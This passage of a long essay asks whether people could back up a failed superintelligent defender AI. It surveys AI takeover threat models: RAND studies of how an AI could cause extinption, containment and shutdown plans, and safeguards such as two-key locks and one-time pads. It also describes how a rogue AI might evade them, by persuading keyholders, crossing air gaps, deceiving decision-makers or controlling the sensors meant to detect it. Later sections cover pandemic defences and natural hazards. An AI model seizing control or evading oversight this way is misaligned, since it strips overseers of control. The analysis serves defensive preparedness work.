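A sceptic can accept all this and reply that, to value a backup, we should weigh each failure by the existential risk it carries instead of just counting failures. Most of that risk may lie in the cases where the backup can't help.

Karnofsky's essay partly supports this reply. He thinks few things have a serious chance of ending civilisation for good. Like Bostrom, he thinks most natural disasters pose little of this risk, and he points out that civilisation came through the world wars and enormous social changes of the past century without seeming close to collapse. He worries about something with human abilities that can outnumber people and control more resources than they do, and he sees few candidates apart from AI. On this view, people would probably survive a non-hostile failure even if they had not prepared for it, and would probably not survive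 a hostile one even if they had.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the reply is. Suppose that of a hundred possible failures of the defender, 70 are non-hostile, each with a 2 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and 30 are hostile, each with a 90 per cent chance. We would then expect 1.4 catastrophes from the non-hostile failures and 27 from the hostile ones. Even a perfect backup for non-hostile failures would prevent only 1.4 of the 28.4, or about 5 per cent. Engineers who prevented a tenth of the hostile failures would avert 2.7, nearly twice as many. So the sceptic can admit that most failures are non-hostile and still think the money should go to preventing hostile ones.

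The 2 per cent figure is the weak point. Civilisation survived its earlier disasters with people who could grow food, treat the sick and repair their own machines, so Karnofsky's evidence of robustness comes from societies with a great deal of independent human capacity. A society that had let a defender do everything for a century might be far more fragile, like the fully automated world whose inhabitants can't run their own factories. A sceptic who assumes that people would survive without a human backup may be counting benefits that came from having one.

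Suppose the 2 per cent figure applies only to a society that has kept its skills, and the figure for one without them is 20 per cent. Abandoning the backup would then raise the expected catastrophes from non-hostile failures from 1.4 to 14, and the total from 28.4 to 41. Keeping it would prevent nearly a third of that total, although it would do nothing in a hostile failure. The value of a backup therefore depends on the gap between the two figures and on the actual mix of hostile and non-hostile failures, which a later section weighs.

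If people would always lose to a superintelligent adversary, the argument does show that they shouldn't count on a human backup when deciding whether to build a defender, or how much risk of a hostile failure to accept. For example, if the builders could halve that risk by testing for another ten years, having plenty of trained engineers and doctors in the world would not be a reason to skip the testing. Those people might still be invaluable if the defender broke down without becoming hostile.

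## Can numbers, preparation or physical limits make up for a gap in intelligence?

Sceptics think nothing people have could make up for a superintelligence's advantage, while Kraus holds that intelligence isn't the same as power. Nobody can test either view on a real superintelligence, but chess players have held contests for years between a cleverer side and a better-equipped one.

### Chess with a handicap

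In chess at odds, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program far stronger than any human, and its developers have built versions for playing at odds. At first they only adjusted the ordinary program to treat its opponent as weaker than itself. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the program became much stronger at odds chess once volunteers trained neural networks for particular handicaps.

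In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem played 31 games against the chess program Leela, which started each one without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had to play almost perfectly to win. Every winner scored at least 97 per cent on a computer check of their moves, and some players who scored over 90 per cent still lost.

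Chess ratings put material and skill on one scale. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. Playing without a rook, Leela scored 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166. That score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela played like someone rated 2321. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at this pace, Leela would be evenly matched without a rook against a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, and without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

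Those handicaps aren't nearly enough in fast games. Leela gave rook odds to grandmasters from the world's top 50 in games with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost to it 14–2 at knight odds. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds versions, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds and was surprised that the larger handicap hadn't helped him more.

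The newest results come from a public challenge in March 2026, in which the chess engine Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games against strong masters, played at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, beat Leela overall, by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost by 25 to 32.

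Extra material can make up for less skill, but it takes far more than most players would guess. Extra time to think helps even more. Leela moves at about the same speed in fast and slow games, so the difference between its results mostly reflects how much better people play when they have more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that difference at about 600 rating points, enough to raise a player's expected score from 50 to 97 per cent. Starting a rook ahead instead of a knight ahead adds only about 200 points. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would take away the advantage that helps them most in chess.

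Players in the March challenge also found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela usually let them repeat moves while it was far behind. A human backup may also only need to hold out, but it might have to do so repeatedly. Unlike a chess game, the conflict need not end with a draw, because a superintelligence that had failed to take over could try again the next day.

Chess probably makes the contest look too easy for people. Both players see the whole board, and neither can invent new pieces or recruit the opponent's. A superintelligence might hide its moves, discover new weapons and recruit human helpers. Chess players can also practise. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he said his many earlier games against Leela at queen odds had helped. People would get no practice games against a hostile superintelligence.

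But calculation also helps more in chess than in the real world, because a good enough player could in principle work out every consequence of a move. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only about ten days, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that no amount of intelligence can remove all of this uncertainty, because perfect measurement seems to be impossible. A superintelligence would therefore need plans that could survive surprises, including many from eight billion frightened people.

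### Could an AI kill everyone?

Numbers might also protect people by making them hard to wipe out. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied this in 2025 at RAND, an American research institute. As Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. Then they tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

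They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Researchers couldn't rule out that an AI could use pathogens to cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A combination of diseases could probably come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

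Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But mass production of far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although they weren't sure what part AI would play.

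In every scenario, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, be able to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and be able to keep running after its human maintainers had died. These requirements are a serious obstacle for an AI that starts on rented servers. A trusted defender like Goertzel's Nanny might already meet all of them except the aim of causing extinction.

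The researchers also considered each threat mostly by itself, though they acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several and that a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI already in control could take as long as it needed to find the remaining communities, and could make people do much of the killing.

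I think the reply is right about an AI that has secure control, and the study doesn't show that people could prevent it from gaining that control. Vermeer's team deliberately counted only complete extinction, which is a high bar. Being numerous and dispersed does little to stop an AI from taking permanent control of people it leaves alive. It helps most with recovery after an attacker has done terrible damage and then stopped working. *Extinction of the human species* adds that a catastrophe could kill everyone only if people's ability to learn about the threat and respond also fell short. A superintelligent adversary, unlike an asteroid, would interfere with that ability.

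### Limits that bind any intelligence

Other RAND researchers have looked for ways to stop a superintelligence before it takes control. Geist and Moon (2025) tried to identify limits that apply to any intelligence, however great. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), propose basing security on such limits in computation, information theory and the manipulation of physical objects. They hypothesize that defenders could close off the reliable methods of attack, leaving a superintelligence only methods that might fail or expose it.

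In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a code that intelligence alone cannot break.

Suppose the message is a five-letter word. Alice shifts each letter along the alphabet by its own random amount, and Bob, who already has the list of shifts, reverses them. There are 26^5 possible lists, or about 11.9 million, all equally likely. For any five-letter word, exactly one of those lists would have produced the text that AIvan intercepted. The text therefore gives him no evidence about which word Alice sent, even if he has unlimited computing power. This works only if the shifts are truly random and Alice and Bob use each list once. AIvan can still try to steal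 the list or persuade one of them to reveal it.

The same approach can protect machines. Gruetzemacher suggests giving large power systems a rapid shutdown that people control physically and no cyberattack can bypass, and requiring two people to authenticate themselves in person before a restart. If a power station's starting circuit had a gap that closed only when two people turned keys in separate rooms, a superintelligence could control every computer in the building and still be unable to start the station. It would have to persuade both people, send a robot to turn the keys, or find its electricity elsewhere.

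If the defender had to persuade two keyholders, and had an independent one in ten chance with each, it would succeed once in a hundred attempts. Most of its failures would also leave somebody who could raise the alarm. The second key adds no protection if whatever persuades one person would also persuade the other, and it adds little if the defender already controls robots in the building.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's proposal, argues that many of the safeguards they favour have already failed against human attackers. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm crossed an air gap, the physical separation meant to protect a computer from outside networks. The commentary also cites Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played a superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He succeeded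 often enough that a human gatekeeper would be an unreliable safeguard.

Still, the commentary accepts that making an AI persuade several people in a row might help. Its greater concern is scale. The world contains a vast number of weapons, vehicles, water systems and power stations, and an attacker needs only some of them. If 200 power stations each had the two-key lock, and the attacker had a 1 per cent chance at each, it would have an 87 per cent chance of starting at least one. Adding a third key at every station would cut this to about 18 per cent but require hundreds more trustworthy people. An AI might also discover a weapon that made all these locks irrelevant.

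Vermeer and Heitzenrater want their safeguards to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but don't claim the safeguards would be perfect. Suppose each risky step in a takeover has a one in five chance of exposing the AI. A plan with ten such steps has only about an 11 per cent chance of staying secret to the end, whereas a plan with two has a 64 per cent chance. Closing the easy routes could therefore make a big difference if it forced the AI to take many more risky steps and people were able to act on the warning when one of them exposed it.

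### Cutting an AI off

Containment means cutting a runaway AI off from whatever it runs on. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. Some of these might be enough by themselves for it to survive in one region. He sorts the possible responses into three classes by how much they disrupt everyone else:

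- **Class 0** stays within a single facility. Operators might watch a system more closely, isolate it or shut down one data centre.
- **Class 1** restricts infrastructure more widely. Authorities might turn off groups of data centres, cut networks and recall robots.
- **Class 2** is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity and industrial production.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Against an adversary, he recommends a planned escalation in which people authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. If they restore everything while the AI is only contained, they may have to start again.

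The harsher responses could themselves be disasters. Losing digital networks for days could break supply chains, and a Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve a Class 2 shutdown for when people are about to lose control of their future. He thinks it should require very strong evidence and a decision at the highest political level.

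A rough calculation shows how hard that decision would be. Suppose that a Class 2 shutdown would kill 400 million people, that it would have an even chance of stopping a rogue AI, and that the AI would otherwise kill all eight billion. If leaders counted only those deaths, they should order the shutdown once they thought the chance of a real attack was above

400 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion) = 10 per cent.

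If better preparation cut the deaths from the shutdown to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, so leaders could act sooner and on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare for the effects of containment by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. People who could run farms, hospitals and waterworks without computer networks would also make a harsh shutdown less deadly. Even in a hostile failure, where ordinary human skills couldn't defeat the AI, they could make it possible to turn off the machines it needed.

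RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* emphasises that these preparations would have to exist before anyone needed them. Gruetzemacher hopes they would also deter an AI by making a takeover less certain to succeed. But he concedes that an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

Vermeer is more pessimistic about countering an AI that has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt society, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes. Using other AIs to hunt the rogue one is still speculative.

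Sceptics would add that a superintelligence would act before people could carry out their plan. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Gathering enough evidence to justify a Class 2 shutdown would take time, and an adversary could use that time to mislead the people who had to decide. A rogue defender makes the problem worse, because it might operate the sensors meant to detect it and the power grid that people were supposed to turn off. Containment could then work only if the builders had kept the switches out of its reach from the beginning.

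### How large a gap can people make up for?

Numbers or preparation seem able to close the capability gap, contrary to the sceptic's premise, if the AI has roughly human ability, few copies, little money and no robots. People vastly outnumber such an AI, and they can shut down the computers it uses if they find them early. The hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky describes would be much harder to beat, but they would need an enormous number of computers, so people who had prepared to disconnect large data centres would still have a chance.

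Preparation matters most against an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Kraus argues that such an AI might struggle to invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, because scientific progress depends on experiments as well as thought. Suppose a new weapon would take human scientists ten years, with five spent thinking and five waiting for experiments. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about two days but would still have to wait five years for the experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to shorten the wait by using simulations, extracting more from existing data, and building faster laboratories. They could be right, but a moderately superhuman AI would be less able to do these things. People could benefit from physical locks, careful monitoring and a workable containment plan during the delay, and without these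 preparations they might not even notice it.

The premise is probably true for an AI as far ahead of people as the definition of superintelligence requires. Physical limits would still apply to it, and a one-time pad would still be unbreakable, but people would have to protect too many things against too many methods, including some that nobody had imagined. They might slow it down or make it less certain of winning, but I wouldn't expect them to hold it off for years.

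Preparation is therefore most promising against an AI that hasn't yet become a superintelligence. A rival that emerged after the defender stopped might begin at about human level, on computers that people could still find and turn off. If people contained it at that stage, they could prevent a non-hostile failure from turning into a hostile one.

Opponents of the chess engine Leela start with extra pieces, and most of them still lose at blitz speed. People facing a defender that turned on them would have no such advantage, because the defender would start with both superior intelligence and most of the resources.

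## Would it take a superintelligence to stop an engineered pathogen?

Engineered pathogens fall between asteroids and hostile AI in how much planning is behind the threat. A virus can't plan, but the person who engineered it may have chosen it because existing drugs and vaccines don't work against it. If one appeared during an outage of the defender, people would have to respond without its superhuman research and robot factories.

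Great intelligence probably helps a lot with designing a vaccine or cure for a new pathogen, since human researchers still have no vaccine against HIV after four decades of trying. But people can also fight an epidemic by keeping the pathogen from spreading between people, and they can do this without understanding it. For example, a filter that catches particles of a certain size catches them whatever they carry.

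In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt argues that a capable attacker could get round any publicly known medicine, so the only reliable defence is to prevent infection. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity team at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), builds on this idea in *The Four Pillars* (2025). His plan relies on protective equipment, clean indoor spaces and early detection to keep society running while scientists study the pathogen and develop drugs and vaccines.

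### How much does a barrier have to block?

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Suppose a barrier blocks a share *e* of the infections that would otherwise happen at the contacts it covers, and that it covers a share *c* of all contacts. Each infected person then infects, on average,

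R0 × (1 − *e* × *c*)

others. The outbreak shrinks if the result is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

If a disease has an R0 of 6 and people use a barrier that blocks 95 per cent of infections at 90 per cent of their contacts, each case leads to an average of 6 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.87 more, and the outbreak shrinks. If coverage falls to 70 per cent, the average rises to 2.0 and the outbreak grows. Starting from 1,000 infected people, the tenth round of infection would produce about 250 new cases at 90 per cent coverage and about a million at 70 per cent. Coverage has to reach 88 per cent to stop this disease. A barrier that blocked only 80 per cent of infections could not stop it alone, because each case would lead to 1.2 more even with full coverage.

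The formula treats all contacts as equally risky. But people take their respirators off at home, where they spend the longest time close to others, so a barrier that covers 90 per cent of contacts may cover much less of the risk. The formula also leaves out immunity among people who recover, the few people who infect dozens of others, and infection from animals, soil or surfaces. It doesn't allow for any delay before people start using the barrier. They would also have to keep using it until the last case was over.

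The value of *e* is hard to measure because a filter that stops 99 per cent of particles doesn't always prevent 99 per cent of infections. Esvelt estimates, very roughly, that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units. Under a common model, breathing in one unit gives a 63 per cent chance of infection, and breathing in five makes infection almost certain. A respirator that stopped 99 per cent of the 10,000 units would still let through 100, so the wearer would almost certainly be infected. In a brief encounter that exposed the wearer to only one unit, the same respirator would cut the risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

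### Respirators for the people who can't stay at home

Snyder-Beattie compares the main kinds of protection by how much they reduce the particles a wearer breathes in:

| Equipment | Reduction in particles | Price each |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Less than 10-fold | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10- to 100-fold | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric half-face respirator | 100- to 1,000-fold or more | $20–80 |
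| Powered air-purifying respirator | About 10,000-fold | $600–2,500 |

He favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery facepiece with replaceable filters, because it protects far better than a disposable mask and a worker can use it for six months without changing the filters. If everyone's respirator also filters the air they breathe out, air passing between two people is filtered twice, and a 100-fold reduction becomes 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might be enough to stop even the most contagious agent that could spread by human breath. But if Esvelt's figure for the measles patient's room is right, even two such respirators would let one unit through, which carries a 63 per cent risk of infection. That figure is for an extreme exposure, so the respirators could work in most encounters and still fail in a sickroom.

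Most people could stay at home if others kept supplying food, water and power. Snyder-Beattie cites studies estimating that 12 to 45 million workers are needed to keep US infrastructure running. Esvelt, who includes health care and critical manufacturing, counts about 34 million Americans, just over 10 per cent of the population. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie thinks a bulk programme could supply 30 million for less than $500 million by the end of 2027.

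Reusable respirators are fairly easy to store. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* that the facepieces often keep for ten years and the filters for five, and that the respirators take up about 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space of equivalent disposable masks. Older models didn't filter exhaled air, but manufacturers have begun to fix this.

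Most of the masks now in storage and in use, however, are disposable, and the Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic* warns that early demand would probably far exceed both the US national stockpile and whatever manufacturers could add. The center's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended a substantial stockpile of reusable respirators, starting with 200,000 for about $10 million. That first purchase would equip one in 150 of the 30 million workers in Snyder-Beattie's plan.

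Workers also have to be willing to wear the equipment. Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific's *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* (2024) recounts that during COVID-19, design flaws often reduced the protection people got and made their jobs harder. Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear respirators properly if infection means certain death. He may be right, but a respirator that seals poorly will still leak, however frightened the wearer is. Esvelt wants a comfortable powered respirator that works even when worn badly, but in 2022 nobody had developed an affordable one.

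### Cleaner air indoors

People have to take off their respirators to eat and sleep, so they also need indoor air that doesn't infect them. In a room where the air mixes well and ventilation removes most of the infectious particles, their concentration is inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. Raising ventilation from two changes to twenty would cut exposure from shared air by about 90%. Aircraft cabins already exceed twenty, and Esvelt notes that when the ventilation was running, passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 there than in most indoor spaces. But bringing ordinary buildings up to that level is expensive and often noisy, and it does little to protect someone directly in front of an infected person.

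Germicidal ultraviolet light can clean the air without moving it. Far-UVC, which has a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres, kills viruses and bacteria but hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes. According to Esvelt, a dose of one or two millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90 per cent of the microbes in air or on surfaces. One US standard limits skin exposure to 478 millijoules per square centimetre a day. Lamps that spread this dose over eight hours would kill about 90 per cent of microbes every one to two minutes, fast enough to clean lingering air. In the one second that a breath might take to reach another person, they would kill at most 4 per cent.

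These lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres when Esvelt wrote, and the more promising LEDs needed to become at least 50 times as efficient to compete. Laboratory tests had shown that the light kills microbes, but nobody had shown how much it reduces infections among people living and working under it. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* attributes the slow progress partly to the US system for buying medical defences, which has spent most of its budget on drugs and vaccines for particular diseases and is poorly equipped to invest in filters, lights or respirators.

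Snyder-Beattie hopes that people could also improvise. They might turn household insulation into air filters and use furnace fans to push clean air into a room, or fill buildings with triethylene glycol, an industrial vapour that seems to kill microbes and be safe to breathe. He aims for randomly chosen people to be able to convert a building within two weeks and reduce pathogens from outside at least a thousandfold. He calls this speculative, and nobody should count on it until researchers have tested it on real buildings.

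### Noticing an outbreak in time

People can't put on respirators against a disease they don't know about. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport. A computer then looks for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, because everything that causes a pandemic has to spread that way, so the method needs no list of threats. Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than a billion dollars a year, and that a basic network at the world's air hubs might cost only tens of millions.

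Snyder-Beattie wants people to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, a month allows ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth. Detection therefore has to come by the time about 0.1 per cent of people, or eight million, have caught the disease. Even a successful warning could come too late for millions. Researchers have begun pilot projects, and SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, lists recent studies of air sampling and waste-water sequencing, but these are still far from a permanent global network.

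A superintelligence could presumably tell much sooner than humans which increasingly common genetic sequence was dangerous. But collecting samples and detecting the increase is routine work for human laboratories, as long as it is funded.

### How fast can people make a vaccine?

After COVID-19, governments and health organisations adopted the 100 Days Mission, a goal of making tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. One of its main backers is CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concluded in January that people could not yet meet the target in many areas and that research funding was falling.

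An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo soon tested them. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire strain, and it had no approved vaccine. The authorities declared the outbreak in May 2026. Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported that volunteers were receiving the first vaccine designed for the virus by 23 July, less than 100 days after the declaration. Reuters' *First human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine begins* (2026) reported 3,748 confirmed cases as of 1 August.

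Researchers did not begin testing whether that vaccine prevents the disease until 30 November. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reported over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by then. The manufacturer had already made about 620,000 doses, but nobody knew whether they worked.

Esvelt notes that scientists can design an effective nucleic-acid vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a virus. Testing, approval, manufacture and distribution take much longer, and a highly contagious virus leaves little time for them. He points out that 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. A vaccine that arrived on day 100 would have missed most of that wave.

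A superintelligent defender would have an advantage at every stage. It might predict which vaccine candidate would work and so need fewer trials, and its factories and robots could deliver doses faster than any health ministry. But it would still have to wait for people to develop immunity after the injection. If infections doubled every three days, even it might need respirators and clean air to slow the spread until the vaccine took effect.

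The Congo outbreak is also a reason not to rely too heavily on barriers. Health workers already know how to block Ebola's transmission by tracing contacts, isolating the sick and protecting the people who care for them. But Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reported that after more than six months, new cases were still appearing among people nobody was monitoring, and most deaths were happening outside treatment centres. In the formula's terms, *c* was too low, even though *e* was good enough. Raising *c* required more trained staff, money and public trust, not a new discovery.

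People with respirators and a tested plan for using them could probably hold out against a single engineered virus that spreads through the air and soon makes people visibly ill. They wouldn't fully replace the defender, which might have caught the attacker before anyone was infected. If essential workers lacked respirators, a very lethal virus could keep them at home, and hunger and failing water systems might then kill people who never caught the disease.

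### Silent spread and several agents at once

HIV spread for decades before scientists discovered it in the 1980s, and severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. Snyder-Beattie considers an airborne disease with a similar delay, which might infect most of the world before anyone understood the danger. Respirators wouldn't help at first because nobody would be wearing them.

Ultraviolet lights and ventilation would already be working, but probably not well enough. Suppose they block 90 per cent of infections in shared buildings, and that half of all contacts happen there. They would reduce an R0 of 1.5 to about 0.8, which would end the outbreak without anyone noticing it. But an R0 of 6 would fall only to 3.3, so stopping the more contagious disease would depend on sequencing.

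If sequencing revealed the disease when 0.1 per cent of people were infected, respirators could protect most of those who were still healthy, and humanity could survive. The eight million already infected would need a treatment, and a superintelligence would be most valuable for finding one. Human researchers needed about thirteen years after identifying HIV to find drug combinations that control it. If the new disease took eight to ten years to become severe, they would have a fair amount of time, though perhaps not enough to save those infected first. If nobody was sequencing, people might learn of the disease only when most of them had it. The best remaining hope might then be that communities it had not reached could rebuild.

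Several pathogens released together would be disastrous for a defence based on vaccines. Scientists would need a separate vaccine for each, and the trials would compete for the same staff and volunteers. With five pathogens, if each vaccine independently had a 70 per cent chance of being ready in time, there would be only a 17 per cent chance of having all five in time.

The number of agents matters much less for barriers. If a respirator blocks all the agents equally well, the formula applies to each one separately, and coverage that stops the most contagious also stops the rest. Barriers therefore work better against this attack than the sceptics' argument suggests. Defence would still be hard, because one of the agents might spread by touch or through body fluids, and hospitals would have to treat every disease at once. Esvelt thinks that even the harshest lockdowns would struggle to contain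 so many outbreaks, and that societies would collapse if essential workers could not or would not keep supplies moving. If those workers had enough equipment, people might hold out; otherwise, many regions would be left trying to recover.

### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Almost all natural proteins are built from left-handed components, and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have these reversed. None exists, and in December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had treated mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their research, but changed their minds when they studied the danger.

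Immune systems often recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, and they might not recognise the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. The microbiologist David Relman, in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, compares the result to everyone having a profound immune deficiency towards this one form of life. Animals and plants could be vulnerable too, and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then persist in soil and dust worldwide.

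The threat from mirror bacteria may not be quite so bad. Slides from the US National Academies list microscopic predators that probably don't depend on handedness to find their food, and suggest that some existing human antibodies might give a little protection. ASM's *Mirror Bacteria* reports that the scientists who raised the warning estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

Medicine could help somewhat, but four approved antibiotics would probably fail against mirror bacteria. In *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, Kleinman and colleagues found a way to test these drugs without making any mirror bacteria. A drug and a bacterium fit together the same way if both are reversed, so a mirror-image antibiotic should affect an ordinary bacterium just as the ordinary antibiotic would affect a mirror one. Mirror images of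 the four drugs had little or no effect on ordinary bacteria.

By the same reasoning, mirror-image antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria. People would not need a superintelligence to choose which drugs to try first, but they would need to make enormous quantities of them. Wang (2026), in *Beyond the immune system*, told an immunology conference that even if the countermeasures worked, supplying them to people, farms and ecosystems would be extremely difficult.

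The transmission formula is little use here because it counts only infections passed between people. If the soil is infectious, stopping every human case won't end the outbreak. Snyder-Beattie is also less confident about respirators, because there is no infected person who could wear one too. He points to the civil-defence shelters in Finland and Switzerland, which filter incoming air but would protect only about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, and only while the food lasted.

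Sixteen million people in shelters would be more than enough to repopulate the world if they could come out again. But when engineers had restored the defender in fifteen years, the bacteria might still be there and the crops outside might be dead. The survivors would then have to grow food in sealed buildings for an unknown length of time, and nobody has shown that a large population could do that. Recovery is possible for small, very well-prepared groups, but it isn't something to rely on. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats countermeasures and resilience as limited fallbacks and concentrates on prevention.

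Mirror bacteria are the sceptics' best example, but they may not show that a superintelligent defender could rescue people from an outbreak, since it might not be able to clear the whole biosphere either. Its main advantage would be stopping anyone from making the bacteria, which people have to attempt now, while no defender exists.

### What has to be ready beforehand

If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows by about a quarter in one day and a thousandfold in a month. Workers who receive respirators from a local stockpile within a day therefore face an outbreak almost the same size as the one laboratories detected, but if they have to wait a month for a factory to make the respirators, the outbreak will be a thousand times larger. Human skill can't make up for that delay, and even a superintelligence would find it hard to.

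A society with a defender could easily let these stores run down. Filters that keep for five years would need replacing four times in twenty quiet years, and a stock for 30 million workers would need about six million new sets a year. Officials would have to keep buying them even while the defender stopped every threat before anyone needed a mask. Sequencing laboratories would also have to stay open, with staff who could interpret the results without the defender.

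80,000 Hours, which interviewed Snyder-Beattie, reports that his team thinks its four-part plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. No outbreak has tested that estimate. The sceptics are probably right about mirror bacteria, a silent disease that nobody is looking for, and any society without stockpiles. They are wrong to infer that people need a superintelligent defence against every pathogen that medicine can't stop. People could use existing technology to make most of what they need against an airborne virus. This would cost a few billion dollars in a country the size of the United States, but they would have to do it before the defender failed.

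## What would natural hazards demand of people during an outage?

Eruptions, solar storms, asteroid impacts and natural pandemics are older than humanity, and many have left traces in ice, rock or written records. Scientists can count these traces to estimate a base rate, the average number of events per year over the long run. The base rate can then be used to calculate how likely a hazard is to occur during an outage. Nobody can say how often to expect an engineered pathogen, because one appears only if somebody makes it.

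### From a yearly rate to an outage

Suppose a hazard strikes λ times a year on average and is equally likely in every year, whatever happened the year before. The chance that an outage of *T* years passes without it is e^(−λ*T*), so the chance of at least one event is

*P* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*).

A hazard that strikes once a century on average has a λ of 0.01. The chance of meeting it is about 9.5 per cent in a ten-year outage and 63 per cent in a hundred-year one. The second figure is below 100 per cent because some centuries have two or three such events and others have none. When λ*T* is small, *P* is almost equal to it, so halving the length of an outage roughly halves the chance of meeting a rare hazard.

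### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

The worst natural hazard would be one that killed everyone. We can't estimate the rate of such events from past extinctions of *Homo sapiens*, because there have been none, and adding up the risks from known hazards might miss unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided both problems in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* by estimating how high the total extinction rate could be, given that humans have survived so far.

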